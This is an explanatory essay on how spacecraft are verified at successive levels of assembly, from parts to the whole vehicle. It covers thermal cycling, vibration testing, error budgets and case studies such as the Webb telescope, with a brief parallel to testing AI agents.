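# Verifying spacecraft and AI agents part by part and as a whole

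## Levels of assembly and what is tested at each

Spacecraft verification means showing, before launch, that a spacecraft meets its requirements. Engineers build a spacecraft by assembling parts into boxes, boxes into groups that perform one function, and groups into the finished vehicle, so they also verify it in stages. A stage at which they can test something as one item is called a level of assembly. Tests at different levels find different faults, so engineers have to decide at which level to check each requirement.

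Similarly, people who test AI agents can test a trained model alone or together with the software that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Spacecraft engineers have had much longer to document their practice. Milne and Kaufman's *General Environmental Verification Specification* dates the first general test specification at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center to 1969.

### One receiver, from circuit board to spacecraft

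A radio receiver that picks up commands from the ground begins as resistors, capacitors and integrated circuits. At this stage, a technician can measure a resistor's resistance but cannot test reception. Once the parts are on a circuit board, an engineer can check whether the solder joints conduct and whether the board amplifies a signal. With its housing, connectors and power regulator, the receiver becomes a unit, which is a single box with its own function. Engineers must wait until this stage to measure what the receiver's specification contains, such as the weakest signal it can decode or whether it still decodes when very hot or very cold.

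Next, engineers combine the receiver with a transmitter and antennas to form the subsystem that communicates with the ground. They can now test whether a command arriving through the real antenna and cable is still strong enough to decode, and whether the receiver keeps working while the transmitter beside it is on. Once the whole spacecraft is assembled, they can test for the first time whether a command is carried out. For example, the receiver passes a command to the flight computer, which switches on a heater, and all three run on the spacecraft's battery instead of a laboratory supply.

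NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *General Environmental Verification Standard (GEVS) for GSFC Flight Programs and Projects* (2021) contains the same shift in what a test can show. After each stage of assembly, engineers run a comprehensive performance test, which checks the hardware and software in detail in all operating modes, within practical limits of cost and schedule. For a unit or subsystem, the test shows that, given appropriate inputs, the item works internally and its outputs stay within limits. For the whole spacecraft, it shows that known stimuli produce the expected responses. The unit or subsystem result depends heavily on which inputs are considered appropriate. Until the receiver is installed in the spacecraft, a person decides what its power supply and incoming signal should look like, and the bench equipment delivers exactly that.

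### The ladder and its names

Milne and Kaufman give the full ladder that Goddard uses, with examples for each rung.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Part | Resistor, capacitor, integrated circuit, connector, bolt |
| Subassembly | Circuit board with its parts, bundle of wires |
| Assembly | Power amplifier, regulator |
| Unit (or component) | Receiver, transmitter, antenna, battery, gyro package |
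| Section | Stacked boxes, or boxes on a shared panel |
| Subsystem | Attitude control, electrical power, propulsion, a science instrument |
| Module | Spacecraft bus (the half that does the housekeeping), science payload |
| System segment | Bus and science payload together |

Environmental tests, which expose hardware to conditions like those of launch and space, generally start with individual units and end with the whole spacecraft. Manufacturers often screen parts and run life tests below the unit level.

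Other organizations use much the same levels under other names. The table below compares Goddard's names with those in NASA's agency-wide *Payload Test Requirements* (2023), the American military standard *MIL STD 1540D*, the international standard *Space systems general test methods for space craft subsystems and units* (published by BSI), and the standard of ECSS, the European body for space standards.

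| Standard | A single box | The whole spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Goddard Space Flight Center | unit or component | payload, spacecraft or system segment |
| NASA | component or unit | payload |
| *MIL STD 1540D* | unit | vehicle |
| BSI | unit | system |
| ECSS | space segment equipment | space segment element |

"Component" is the word most likely to mislead. At Goddard it means a whole box, while the European standard, in BSI's edition *Space engineering testing*, places components below the equipment level, along with parts and assemblies. "Payload" is nearly as misleading because it can mean the entire spacecraft or only the part that carries out the mission.

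Not every spacecraft has every level of assembly. NASA recognizes only two levels for small spacecraft, typically those under 454 kilograms, because builders usually assemble them directly from boxes. Some subsystems are also not single physical objects. The parts of an attitude control subsystem, for example, may be spread across the spacecraft, so engineers can't mount it on a shaker as one piece. In that case, NASA Goddard Space Flight Center has engineers run the environmental tests on physical items, such as units or sections, though they may still test the subsystem's functional performance.

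### Dividing a requirement among the parts

The receiver's specification is derived from that of the larger system. In *Understanding the Enterprise Value of Test*, Weigel and Warmkessel (2001) describe how developers usually turn users' needs into a system specification, then divide its requirements among the system's elements. A preliminary design review sets the requirements baseline, and a later critical design review approves the detailed design.

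An invented example shows how the division works and where it can go wrong. Suppose a space telescope must point to within 0.10 degrees of its target. Engineers find four sources of error: the star tracker (a camera that works out the spacecraft's orientation from the stars), the alignment between tracker and telescope, the bending of the structure as it warms and cools, and the wheels that turn the spacecraft. They allow each source 0.05 degrees. If the four errors are independent, they combine as the root of the sum of their squares, and

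$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.10.$$

Now suppose that sunlight on one side of the structure bends it and also shifts the tracker's alignment in the same direction. Those two errors are no longer independent, so they add directly, to 0.10 degrees, and the total rises to about 0.12. The telescope misses its target even though every part meets its own requirement. The same thing happens if the errors are all independent but the list omits a fifth source, such as a vibrating pump that contributes another 0.05 degrees, which makes the total about 0.11.

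So the requirements on the parts imply the requirement on the whole only if the list of contributors is complete and the contributions combine as the engineers assumed. Testing a part such as the star tracker gives evidence only about that part, so the parts can pass any number of these tests without anyone having tested those two conditions.

The premise can also lead to overly cautious estimates. Engineers at NASA Goddard Space Flight Center use a similar rule for launch loads. They take the steady load $S$, the low-frequency load $L$ and the random vibration load $R$ along each axis, and calculate the combined load as $S \pm \sqrt{L^2 + R^2}$. But the steady and dynamic loads peak at different times during the flight, and Goddard warns that combining the peaks may give too conservative an estimate.

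It's hard to see how several companies could build one spacecraft without dividing the requirements, but somebody has to make sure the premise holds. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center wants a verification plan to describe every case where the evidence relies on measurements or analyses from another level of assembly, and wants analyses to account for tolerances that build up. This is difficult because, as Weigel and Warmkessel point out, different organizations often develop the bus and the payload, which don't physically meet until the final stage of integration. Engineers often have to combine an analysis of one component with a test of another to show that the system meets a requirement, and they can test some requirements only on the whole spacecraft.

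### Proving the design and checking the copy

Verification includes more than tests. Weigel and Warmkessel list six methods from the American military standard: analysis, inspection, demonstration, similarity to already verified hardware, qualification tests and acceptance tests.

A qualification test is meant to prove the design. Engineers expose the hardware to harsher conditions than they expect in flight and check that it still performs. Once the design has qualified, an acceptance test checks the workmanship of a particular item at roughly the levels expected in flight. For a batch of ten identical receivers, engineers might qualify the design once, on an eleventh receiver that will never fly, called a prototype, and then run an acceptance test on each of the ten. NASA requires the prototype's makers to use the same drawings, materials, tooling and inspection methods as for the flight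 hardware, because otherwise its survival would be weak evidence about the others.

Many projects build only one spacecraft and can't spare a prototype, so they use protoflight testing. This combines qualification and acceptance in one test of the item that will fly, with the severity of the former and the duration of the latter. Goddard and NASA as a whole both treat this as the normal case. Goddard's figures in the table show the compromise. The limit in the table is the maximum level that engineers expect in flight. For vibration, they set it so that the flight has an estimated 95 percent probability of staying below it.

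| Test | Prototype qualification | Protoflight | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural load | 1.25 × limit | 1.25 × limit | 1.0 × limit |
| Random vibration | limit + 3 dB, 2 minutes per axis | limit + 3 dB, 1 minute per axis | limit, 1 minute per axis |
| Thermal vacuum | 10 °C beyond predicted extremes | 10 °C beyond | 5 °C beyond |

An increase of three decibels doubles the vibration power. The protoflight item gets the doubled vibration for half as long as a prototype, which leaves it more life for the launch. But NASA sets the prototype durations to show that the hardware can endure the fatigue of ground tests and flight together, so a project that flies its only copy gives up some of that evidence.

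Three kinds of environmental test come up again and again:

- A vibration test shakes the item on a machine, or with intense sound in the acoustic version, to show that it can survive launch and to expose bad solder joints and loose fasteners.
- A thermal vacuum test operates the item in an airless chamber while its temperature cycles between hot and cold extremes.
- An electromagnetic compatibility test measures the electrical noise that the item gives off, through its cables and as radio waves, and checks that it still works amid the noise it will meet in flight.

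These tests also screen for hidden defects by stressing hardware until the defects cause visible failures. A test that only matches a mild expected environment may not stress a bad joint enough to break it, so Goddard sets minimum test levels. Milne and Kaufman give 138 decibels as the minimum for an acoustic test, even when engineers expect a quieter launch.

The same test can be repeated at successive levels of assembly. In the thermal program that Milne and Kaufman describe, a receiver would normally go through four hot-and-cold cycles as a unit, four more in its subsystem and four on the spacecraft, for a total of twelve. Vibration testing varies more between levels. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center requires a random vibration test for every unit and an acoustic test for every whole spacecraft, and lets projects drop either test at other levels if an assessment justifies it.

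### Two meanings of "emergent"

Engineers use the word "emergent" for two things that call for quite different tests.

The first is a property that the designers want and that only the whole system has, such as pointing accuracy. The star tracker has a measurement error and the wheels have a torque, but pointing accuracy belongs to the tracker, wheels, structure and software working together. This property is emergent but expected. The specification gives it a number that serves as a pass mark, and engineers can plan a test or an analysis for the level of assembly at which the property first exists.

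The second is behavior that nobody wanted or predicted, and that also appears only when the parts work together. For example, a receiver might miss commands whenever a particular heater switches on. No requirement covers the two together, so nobody has a reason to write a test for the pair. Engineers can instead operate the assembled spacecraft in many realistic conditions and watch it closely. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center recommends operating and monitoring all components during every environmental test where practicable.

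Goddard's definitions cover surprises of this sort. A failure is a departure from specification, while an anomaly is broader and includes an unexpected event that is merely "inconsistent with proper system behavior". A spacecraft could therefore show an anomaly while meeting every written limit, and a test team that looked only at pass marks would miss it.

### Why the level matters more when nobody can make repairs

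Weigel and Warmkessel compare spacecraft with television sets, which they say manufacturers sold without switching them on because a good enough production line made the test unnecessary. Spacecraft makers had no such line. In 2001 a typical production run was a single spacecraft, assembled largely by hand, that cost between $100 million and more than $1 billion. The first copy was usually the one that flew. Most spacecraft can't be brought back for repair as an aircraft can, and a replacement might wait years for a launch.

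If a unit test misses a fault in the receiver, a later test may still catch it, but no test follows the last one on the ground. According to ECSS (2012), experience has shown that incomplete or improper ground testing leads to problems that engineers discover late, or to failures in orbit.

Spacecraft makers believe that the cost of fixing a fault rises about tenfold with each higher level of integration, according to Weigel and Warmkessel. The companies in their research had not kept detailed enough records of the hours employees spent on faults to confirm that figure. Some increase is plausible, since replacing a board in a receiver on a bench is easier than taking a spacecraft apart to reach the receiver. This is one reason to test at low levels of assembly, and a NASA course on American military test requirements gives the aim of finding hidden defects at the lowest possible level. But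 a receiver that stops picking up signals only when a heater elsewhere on the spacecraft switches on will pass every test on its own bench. Engineers have to catch that fault after they join the two and before launch.

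## Choosing the level at which to verify a requirement

If a receiver fails only when a heater runs, engineers need to test the assembled spacecraft to find the fault. But a cracked solder joint inside the same receiver may pass every test at that level and fail a year into the mission. Engineers have to plan for both faults, and the main standards recommend both testing the whole spacecraft and finding faults in the smallest possible piece, which seems to conflict.

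### Two rules and their wording

NASA Goddard Space Flight Center endorses "full systems verification", in which engineers test the entire spacecraft under conditions that simulate flight as realistically as possible. Goddard allows exceptions and expects projects to need some. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *JPL Design Principles* (2025) include a related rule, "Test As You Fly", under which engineers test a system in conditions that match or exceed those of flight, then fly it only within the range they have tested.

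The American military tradition starts with the smallest parts. Welch (2026), in *Introduction & Application of SSC-S-016*, a set of slides on the current military standard for space vehicles, gives the aim of finding hidden defects at the "lowest possible level of assembly", because tests at that level are better at showing that something is wrong and repairs disrupt the program less.

Under the Department of Defense's *Product Verification Requirements for Launch, Upper Stage, and Space Vehicles* (1999), better known as MIL-STD-1540D, engineers should generally verify design and manufacturing requirements at the "lowest level of assembly practicable". They should verify requirements that integration affects, such as external interfaces, at the "highest practical level of assembly". The second phrase, which may be older than the standard, also describes Goddard's preference well, though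 Goddard uses other words.

The military standard contains both rules and applies them to different requirements. The high-level rule is easy to miss because the Department of Defense left out the details of verifying software and integrated systems, which it considered too extensive for the document. It warned readers not to conclude from the omission that this work matters less.

Both rules also depend on what is practical, which leaves much of the decision to the engineer.

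### Screening for defects and demonstrating performance

Engineers can resolve most of the conflict by stating what a test is for. Welch distinguishes screening from performance verification. Screening looks for hidden defects by applying stresses more severe than the hardware will meet in use. Performance verification runs the hardware through its operations in a realistic environment to show that it meets its specification.

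It's hard to make one test both harsh and realistic. To stress the cracked solder joint, engineers can heat and cool the receiver quickly in a small chamber with fans, so that its materials expand and contract by different amounts and pull at the joint. Those rapid changes require moving air, which the receiver won't have around it in orbit. A vacuum chamber shows more accurately how hot the receiver will run, but changes temperature more slowly.

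Welch's list of thermal tests shows how a test's purpose affects the level at which it is done. A thermal balance test holds the hardware in simulated flight conditions to check the heaters, radiators and insulation that control its temperature, and the computer model that predicts that temperature.

| Test | Main purpose | Unit | Subsystem | Whole spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal cycling in air or nitrogen | Screening | Primary test | Optional | Optional |
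| Thermal vacuum | Performance, survival and switching on | Primary test for units sensitive to vacuum | Primary test | Primary test |
| Thermal balance | Temperature control and its model | Not used | Some subsystems | Primary test |

Thermal balance should be tested close to the level of the whole spacecraft, because a box's temperature depends on its neighbors and on what it is bolted to. Thermal cycling is better done close to the level of individual units, since a small item can change temperature quickly and engineers can watch it closely.

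A test of the whole system can also catch defects in individual parts that earlier screening missed. Before the first space shuttle flight, engineers fired three main engines together, fed by a flight-like fuel tank. *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, by Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, reports that this series of 18 tests revealed at least four significant failures. The remedies included closer inspection of brazed joints and tighter control of welding material, which suggests that some of the problems with the parts came from how they were made. Relying on a test of the whole to find such defects would be risky, however, because it reveals a defect only if the stress that reaches the part is enough to expose it.

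### What makes a level impractical

The most obvious limit is size, because a chamber has to hold the item with its antennas and solar panels in the position the test requires, and some spacecraft are too large once they unfold. NASA also says that engineers may be unable to simulate weightlessness or interface conditions on Earth, and considers it appropriate to tailor the tests and add analysis in those cases. For example, a light boom that swings out easily in orbit may sag under its own weight in a test hall. Engineers can hang it from cables, but then they are testing the boom and the cables together.

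Engineers also lose access as the spacecraft comes together. On the bench, they can give the receiver weaker and weaker signals and probe any point in its circuits. Once the receiver is installed, they depend mostly on the measurements that the spacecraft transmits. For this reason, the Department of Defense says a project should test an assembly before moving to the next level if the project can't collect useful data at that level or can't prove there that the assembly works as designed.

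In other cases, testing the whole spacecraft doesn't stress a part enough. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center gives this reason for running some tests at lower levels, where engineers can apply enough stress to uncover flaws in design and workmanship. When loudspeakers shake a whole spacecraft, the structure may absorb much of the vibration before it reaches a circuit board deep inside. In a thermal test, the most delicate unit limits how hot the others can get. If the battery can't withstand the heat needed to stress the receiver, engineers have to test the receiver at that heat before they install it.

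A requirement can also be verified at too low a level. The Department of Defense mentions tubing and wiring as items that projects vibration-test at higher levels of assembly. Shaking a bundle of wires on its own would show little, because it lacks the clamps and brackets that determine how it will move during launch.

Some tests might damage the spacecraft. The Department of Defense asks projects to test at a lower level when a failure at a higher level, such as a burst tank, could damage other hardware or injure people. Engineers can also replace the dangerous part of a test, for example by firing a simulated charge to check the circuit that sets off a launch vehicle's destruct charge. Even a successful test uses up some of the hardware's life, and the project has to prove that enough remains for the mission. The Aerospace Corporation's *Integration & Verification Planning*, a checklist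 for people who oversee space projects, includes weighing the risk that tests pose to flight hardware and considering whether another method would be better.

Finally, some elements are not assembled until they are in space, so no test on the ground can include the finished system, whatever the project's budget.

### How engineers divided the Webb telescope's cold test

The James Webb Space Telescope was too large to test whole in flight conditions. It observes infrared light, so its mirrors and instruments must be at about −230 °C, while the spacecraft bus on the other side of its sunshield stays warm. The open sunshield measures about 21 by 14 meters, and no chamber could hold the unfolded observatory with simulated sunlight on one side and deep cold on the other.

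Engineers therefore tested the two halves of the observatory separately. In 2017 they cooled the telescope and its instruments together for about three months in a large vacuum chamber at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston. They tested the other half, the bus and sunshield, in California, and joined the two in 2019.

In the Houston test, engineers could check whether the mirrors and instruments lined up when cold, which they couldn't have done by testing either alone. But they couldn't measure how much heat would pass from the real bus and sunshield to the real telescope, because test equipment stood in for the bus and sunshield and set the temperatures at the boundary. For the complete observatory, they had to rely on a thermal model that they had checked against the separate tests.

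Webb cooled to its operating temperature after its launch in December 2021, so the model was good enough. But one success is weak evidence about how well the method would work for another spacecraft. It probably helped that the division followed the sunshield, which is designed to let as little heat as possible across. If engineers have to split a test, they should look for a boundary where the two sides affect each other in only a few ways, each of which can be measured or limited.

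### Artemis elements that first meet in space

NASA's Artemis program, which aims to return astronauts to the Moon, faces a harder version of this problem. For Artemis I, an uncrewed flight, NASA could assemble the rocket and the Orion capsule at Kennedy Space Center in Florida and connect them to the ground equipment. But under the plans Gill and colleagues worked from, from Artemis III onward, Orion, the lunar landers and parts of a small station would launch separately and meet for the first time in space.

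Engineers can partly imitate connecting the elements by linking laboratories that reproduce each element's electronics. They did so before Artemis I, with laboratories in Alabama, Colorado and Florida and portable simulators that the programs exchanged. Connections over such distances weaken and delay signals, so the laboratories don't behave quite like elements plugged into each other. Gill and colleagues report that many issues still appeared only when the actual flight and ground systems were connected at Kennedy. They don't count these issues or say how serious they were, and they work on the programs for which they recommend more testing. Still, their report is a reason to be careful about treating a simulator as equal to the hardware. The later missions would have no final assembly at the launch site, where engineers could find problems that the simulators missed.

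The International Space Station is a precedent for checking parts together before launch. Its planners first intended to "ship and shoot", giving each element little more than a health check at the launch site. As they realized how complex the connections and operations were, they added a campaign in which engineers joined several elements on the ground, in arrangements that represented those planned for orbit.

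For Artemis, a similar campaign would have to fit into the last few months before flight, when the hardware is ready but the schedule has little slack. Some elements can't be connected in Earth's gravity, and some may not be in the same building. Gill and colleagues therefore want each proposed test to go through a technical and management review, with priority for those that reduce the most risk. These tests would be done in addition to all the planned verification.

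They also propose a way to track what could not be tested. For each planned test, engineers compare the test setup and operations with those of the flight. They record each difference as an exception, assess how it could affect the crew and the mission, look for ways to reduce the risk, and record any risk that remains. This stops engineers from treating a laboratory pass as proof that the system will work in orbit, though it doesn't make an untested connection any safer.

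### Which tests settle a pointing requirement

Many requirements need evidence from more than one level. For example, suppose a telescope must point to within 30 arcseconds of its target (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Three sources contribute to the pointing error. The sizes below are invented, and each is a typical (root-mean-square) error.

| Source of error | Size in arcseconds | Test that measures it |
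|---|---|---|
| Star tracker | 10 | Unit test with artificial stars, at several temperatures |
| Bending between tracker and telescope | 15 | Thermal test of the joined structure, measuring the angle between the two mounts |
| Wheels and their control | 20 | Unit test of the forces from each wheel, then a subsystem test with the control software and a model of the structure |

If the errors are independent, the total is

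$$\sqrt{10^2 + 15^2 + 20^2} = 26.9,$$

which is within the limit. If one cause drives all three in the same direction, they add up to 45, and the telescope fails by a wide margin.

The tests in the table establish the individual errors of 10, 15 and 20 arcseconds. They also establish a maximum combined error of 45 arcseconds, provided that the list of errors is complete and none of them grows after assembly, because three errors of those sizes can't combine to more than their sum. If the telescope's limit were 50 arcseconds, these tests would be enough. To claim a combined error of 26.9 arcseconds, engineers also need evidence that the errors are independent, which no test of a single source can provide.

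A weak connection is enough to cause trouble. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between each pair of errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. The total is then

$$\sqrt{725 + 1300\rho},$$

and it reaches 30 when $\rho$ is only about 0.13. Nor do all three errors have to be involved. If just the two smallest move together, the total is $\sqrt{(10+15)^2 + 20^2}$, or 32.0.

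Heat is again a likely common cause, because sunlight that bends the structure could also warm the tracker's detector and change the friction in the wheels. To check this, engineers can place the assembled spacecraft in a thermal vacuum chamber, heat one side as the Sun would, and record all three effects at once. The spacecraft can't turn freely in the chamber, so they would use the measurements in a simulation to calculate the final pointing error.

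Engineers should change the heating deliberately in large steps, which can make a shared effect stand out. If they only recorded the errors and looked for a pattern, they would need more than 200 independent readings to distinguish a correlation of 0.13 from zero with reasonable confidence (two standard errors), and a chamber test may offer only a few separate hot and cold periods. However, changing the heating tests only the causes they have thought of. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory warns, for example, that the structure's natural vibrations can interact with the pointing control system, which heating one side of the spacecraft wouldn't necessarily reveal.

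If the test shows a connection, the engineers may still be able to meet the requirement by shading the structure, correcting the tracker's readings for temperature, or restricting how long the telescope may face a given direction. Such a restriction follows the laboratory's rule of flying only within tested conditions, but it reduces observing time.

### Does a repair cost ten times more at each level?

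Weigel and Warmkessel couldn't confirm the belief that a repair costs ten times more at each higher level of assembly. Training material from the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the American government on space programs, uses the same factor of ten to compare a repair on a vehicle with one on a unit.

If the cost of a repair rises tenfold from unit to subsystem and tenfold again from subsystem to spacecraft, a late repair costs 100 times as much as an early one. In the Aerospace Corporation's version of this claim, it costs 10 times as much.

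How much more a repair costs on the spacecraft than on the bench can decide whether a unit test is worth running. Suppose the test costs \$100,000 and repairing a certain fault on the bench costs \$20,000. If the repair would cost ten times as much on the spacecraft, catching the fault early saves \$180,000, and the test pays for itself if it has at least a 56 percent chance of catching it. If the repair would cost 100 times as much, the saving is \$1.98 million, and a chance of about 5 percent is enough. These figures are invented and leave out faults that would reach orbit, which could matter far more than the cost of repairs, but they show why "ten times" is too vague to determine whether the test is worthwhile.

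Comparing the average cost of early and late repairs can also mislead, because faults that appear only on the assembled spacecraft are often of a different kind, such as interference between two units. They might be expensive to diagnose at any level, and no earlier test of one unit could have found them. A fair comparison would follow similar faults found at different levels and count the hours spent on diagnosis, disassembly, repair and retesting, as well as the delay to everyone else. Weigel and Warmkessel found no evidence on whether discovering faults late might be cheaper overall, once a project subtracts the cost of the early tests it skips.

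After reaching and repairing a faulty box, engineers still have to test the repair. Gill and colleagues report that before shuttle flight STS-93, technicians used two pins to plug damaged oxygen tubes in an engine. Because this counted as a standard repair, nobody test-fired the engine afterward. A pin came out in flight and damaged the nozzle. Of the 19 pins that had come out in ground tests, 18 did so during the first firing, so a test firing after the repair would probably have exposed the problem.

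Without using a multiplier, the Department of Defense asks for an earlier test where a failure at the next level would require extensive rework and retesting, or where the next test would come too late to fix a failure without delaying the project. A project team can judge both conditions from its own plans.

### Assigning a requirement to one or more levels

The following steps turn these considerations into a procedure. An engineer can apply it to each requirement in turn.

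1. Decide whether the test should demonstrate performance or screen for defects. If it should do both, plan for each separately.
2. For performance, list everything that takes part in the function, including software, power and heat from neighboring units. Start with the lowest level at which all of it is present.
3. For screening, find the lowest level at which the stress reaches the suspected defect and somebody can see the resulting failure.
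4. Check that the level is practical. The item has to fit in the facility, engineers need access to it, the test must not put the hardware at undue risk, and all the elements have to be available on the ground.
5. If it isn't practical, test the largest pieces that are, and connect the results by analysis. Write down each assumption in that analysis, such as the independence of two errors, and find a test for it.
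6. Add an earlier test wherever a failure at the chosen level could cause damage, extensive rework or a delay that the schedule can't absorb.
7. Record any remaining difference between the test and the flight, its possible consequences and the person who accepted the risk. Where possible, restrict operations to the conditions that the tests covered.
8. After a repair or design change, go through the steps again and repeat every test whose result may no longer hold.

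## Testing units before they are joined

Engineers screen for hidden defects mostly on single units, before joining them. The number of defects they find depends on the stress they apply, and the test equipment that stands in for the rest of the spacecraft can hide faults.

### A receiver's acceptance tests

Welch describes how engineers run acceptance tests on an electronic unit, such as a receiver, under SSC-S-016, the current American military standard. They begin with a performance test at room temperature, measuring everything in the receiver's specification. This exposes wrong parts, wiring mistakes and badly adjusted circuits, and provides a baseline for later readings.

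Next, engineers shake the receiver to expose loose screws and weak joints or wires. A break can stay hidden, however, because the test is short and the ends of a broken wire may still touch. This is one reason they run the thermal tests afterward. As the receiver warms and cools, its materials expand and contract, the ends separate, and the circuit fails while engineers are monitoring it.

These early steps can find most faults. *Thermal Test Tailoring Guidelines for Class C and D Space Programs* (Welch, 2021) uses data that D. A. Smith, a Lockheed engineer, published in 1988 on 65 units. Of the 154 failures in those units, 116 appeared in the first 48 hours, before thermal testing began.

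Engineers then put the receiver in a chamber with fans for ten thermal cycles between −24 and +61 °C, a range that well-built electronic parts can handle. The temperature changes by 3 to 5 °C per minute. Each cycle strains the solder joints, so a crack can grow until contact fails. Engineers keep the receiver on while the temperature changes, because some connections fail only then. At each extreme they wait at least an hour before testing, because the inside of the box takes longer to reach the temperature than the base plate, where the sensors are. They also check that the receiver can start when very hot or very cold, and look for parts whose behavior changes with temperature, such as a crystal oscillator that drifts off frequency.

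Four more cycles follow in a vacuum. Air carries heat away from hot parts, so a chip that conducts heat poorly to the base plate may stay cool in air but overheat in vacuum. Vacuum also exposes some electrical discharges, such as multipaction, in which a radio field drives electrons back and forth between two surfaces and they knock out more electrons each time. Engineers may run these four cycles in air instead if earlier tests of the design showed that vacuum makes no difference. A receiver would still need the vacuum cycles because it contains radio-frequency parts.

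The last thermal step is burn-in, in which the receiver runs hot, or keeps cycling, until its thermal tests total 200 hours. Burn-in is meant to expose parts that are weak from the start but fail only after time at high temperature. The 2026 revision of the standard reduces the total to 150 hours, or 175 for units with internal backup circuits. The 14 cycles may take nearly that long by themselves, so little burn-in is often left. In Smith's data, burn-in found only 2 of the 38 failures that remained when thermal testing began.

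Engineers then repeat the performance test and compare the results with the baseline. The receiver must also complete its last three thermal cycles in air without a failure, so a project cannot repair it in the final cycle and send it on.

If the receiver passes every test, it may be well made, but *Early Environmental Screening of Spacecraft Electronic Units using Pre-Unit-Level Thermal Testing* (Welch, 2015) lists three other possible reasons why a test finds nothing: the stress was too weak to turn the defect into a failure, the measurements missed the failure, or the hardware wasn't sensitive to that environment. The test record looks much the same in all four cases, so anyone judging a clean result needs to know how hard engineers stressed the unit and what they measured during the test.

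### What the receiver goes through after assembly

The thermal vacuum test of the whole spacecraft, which a project has to run anyway, makes up poorly for unit tests that were weakened to save time. In Welch's example, engineers test several units one at a time, over ranges of 75 to 85 °C, and then mount them together on a panel. One unit has a cold limit of 0 °C and another has a hot limit of 50 °C, so the engineers can plan a range of at most 50 °C for the panel.

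In the test, the units' temperature changes by only 30 °C, from about 10 to 40 °C, because the spacecraft's thermal control protects them from the temperatures that would expose their defects. Heaters switch on before the units get very cold, and heat pipes, sealed tubes that carry heat from warm places to cool ones, even out the remaining temperature differences. Engineers also start the hold at each extreme when the first sensor in a zone reaches its target, even if other units in the zone haven't got there.

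The standard has a formula for comparing the fatigue from different thermal tests. It takes the damage as proportional to the number of cycles $N$ times the temperature range $\Delta T$ to the power 1.4. The equivalent number of cycles over 85 °C is then

$$N_{\text{eq}} = N \left(\frac{\Delta T}{85}\right)^{1.4}.$$

A whole-spacecraft test usually has four cycles. Over 30 °C, they come to

$$4 \times \left(\frac{30}{85}\right)^{1.4} = 4 \times 0.233 = 0.93.$$

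| Test | Cycles | Range | Equivalent cycles over 85 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit qualification | 27 | 105 °C | 36.3 |
| Unit acceptance | 14 | 85 °C | 14 |
| Whole spacecraft, as planned | 4 | 50 °C | 1.9 |
| Whole spacecraft, in practice | 4 | 30 °C | 0.93 |

By this measure, the whole-spacecraft test strains a solder joint slightly less than one unit cycle does. Engineers would need about 60 cycles across a 30 °C range to match the 14 unit cycles.

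The formula covers only fatigue damage and leaves out hours spent at high temperature, the speed of temperature changes and the effects of vacuum. Extra cycles also cannot make up for a temperature that the receiver never reaches. A joint that loses contact only below freezing will stay closed through any number of cycles between 10 and 40 °C.

The result also depends on the choice of formula, so 0.93 is less precise than it looks. *Investigation of Thermal Test Effectiveness for Spacecraft Electronic Units Using Precipitation Efficiencies* (Welch, 2011) found that the fatigue equations in an earlier draft of the standard call for many more cycles than those in MIL-HDBK-344, a military handbook on stress screening. With an exponent of 1 instead of 1.4, the four cycles would equal 1.4 unit cycles, and with an exponent of 2 they would equal 0.5, but both results, like 0.93, are far below 14.

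### Are eight cycles enough?

Thermal cycles take time, so projects often ask to run 8 instead of 14. To compare the two, engineers use test effectiveness, which is the number of failures a test finds divided by the number available to be found. The number available includes failures found in the test itself, in all later ground tests and in about the first 30 to 45 days of flight.

Welch reports that half of the failures appear in the first cycle, and that testing finds about 85 percent of defects after eight cycles and about 95 percent after 14. These figures come from a curve fitted to 1,047 units in a study by C. P. Wright and 1,506 in a study by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Lockheed Martin. On this curve, stopping at eight cycles instead of 14 triples the share of defects missed, from about 5 to 15 percent.

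Welch estimates that two to four more hidden defects would then reach spacecraft assembly, and that one to three would probably fly. He doesn't show the calculation, but we can work backward from his estimate. If two to four defects are an extra tenth of the total, the units had 20 to 40 defects. In Wright's data, about 7 percent of units failed in the first cycle. If those were half of all the failures, a spacecraft would need roughly 150 to 300 units to have 20 to 40 defects, which would make it a large one. For small spacecraft with 20 units each, the same reasoning gives about one extra escaped defect for every four spacecraft.

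A bigger difficulty is that the datasets disagree. Eight cycles found 88 percent of the failures in Wright's data but only 45 percent in another set Welch shows beside it. Welch calls the two consistent because both contain many failures after the eighth cycle and nearly the same share of units failed in the first cycle. But a project that expects to miss 12 percent of its defects would plan very differently from one that expects to miss 55 percent. In Smith's data, 36 of the 38 failures that remained when thermal testing began, or 95 percent, appeared within eight cycles. His count ends with burn-in, however, so it leaves out any defects found during assembly or flight.

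Part of the spread may come from differences in how many cycles the units went through. Wright's units all went through at least 21, so his data could include late failures, whereas a factory that stops at eight can't record a failure in the ninth. Differences in parts, designs and measurements could also matter. The evidence supports the claim that failures continue after eight cycles, but it doesn't establish how many. It also leaves some doubt about the 95 percent figure for 14 cycles, and the units in the 45 percent dataset may not have gone through that many cycles. Welch and Wright both helped write the requirement for 14 cycles, so they aren't neutral judges of it.

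Other organizations use fewer thermal cycles. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center asks for eight cycles on a unit, all in vacuum, over a range based on the temperatures it predicts for the mission. According to NASA, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory traditionally held hardware at hot and cold extremes instead of cycling it many times, because of evidence that cycling uses up the hardware's life. Units for the Voyager spacecraft went through one cycle on their own and one more in the assembled system, plus any retests. The laboratory kept temperature changes below 30 °C per hour, whereas the military standard requires changes at least six times as fast.

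Before the flight units go through their 14 cycles, the military standard requires a qualification unit of the same design to survive the equivalent of about 36, so the flight units should have plenty of life left despite the wear. A protoflight project doesn't have this evidence because it has no separate qualification unit.

Welch describes a program to build three small satellites in which the engineers, to save time and money, planned only four thermal cycles per unit and no vacuum test of the units. So many units failed that the engineers added four cycles for each assembled satellite, in air, over a range of 70 °C. By the fatigue formula, these four cycles were equivalent to about three unit cycles, far more than in the example of the panel. The satellites' low weight, about 70 kilograms each, probably helped. Even so, Welch concluded that the weaker unit tests had let defects escape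 to higher levels of assembly.

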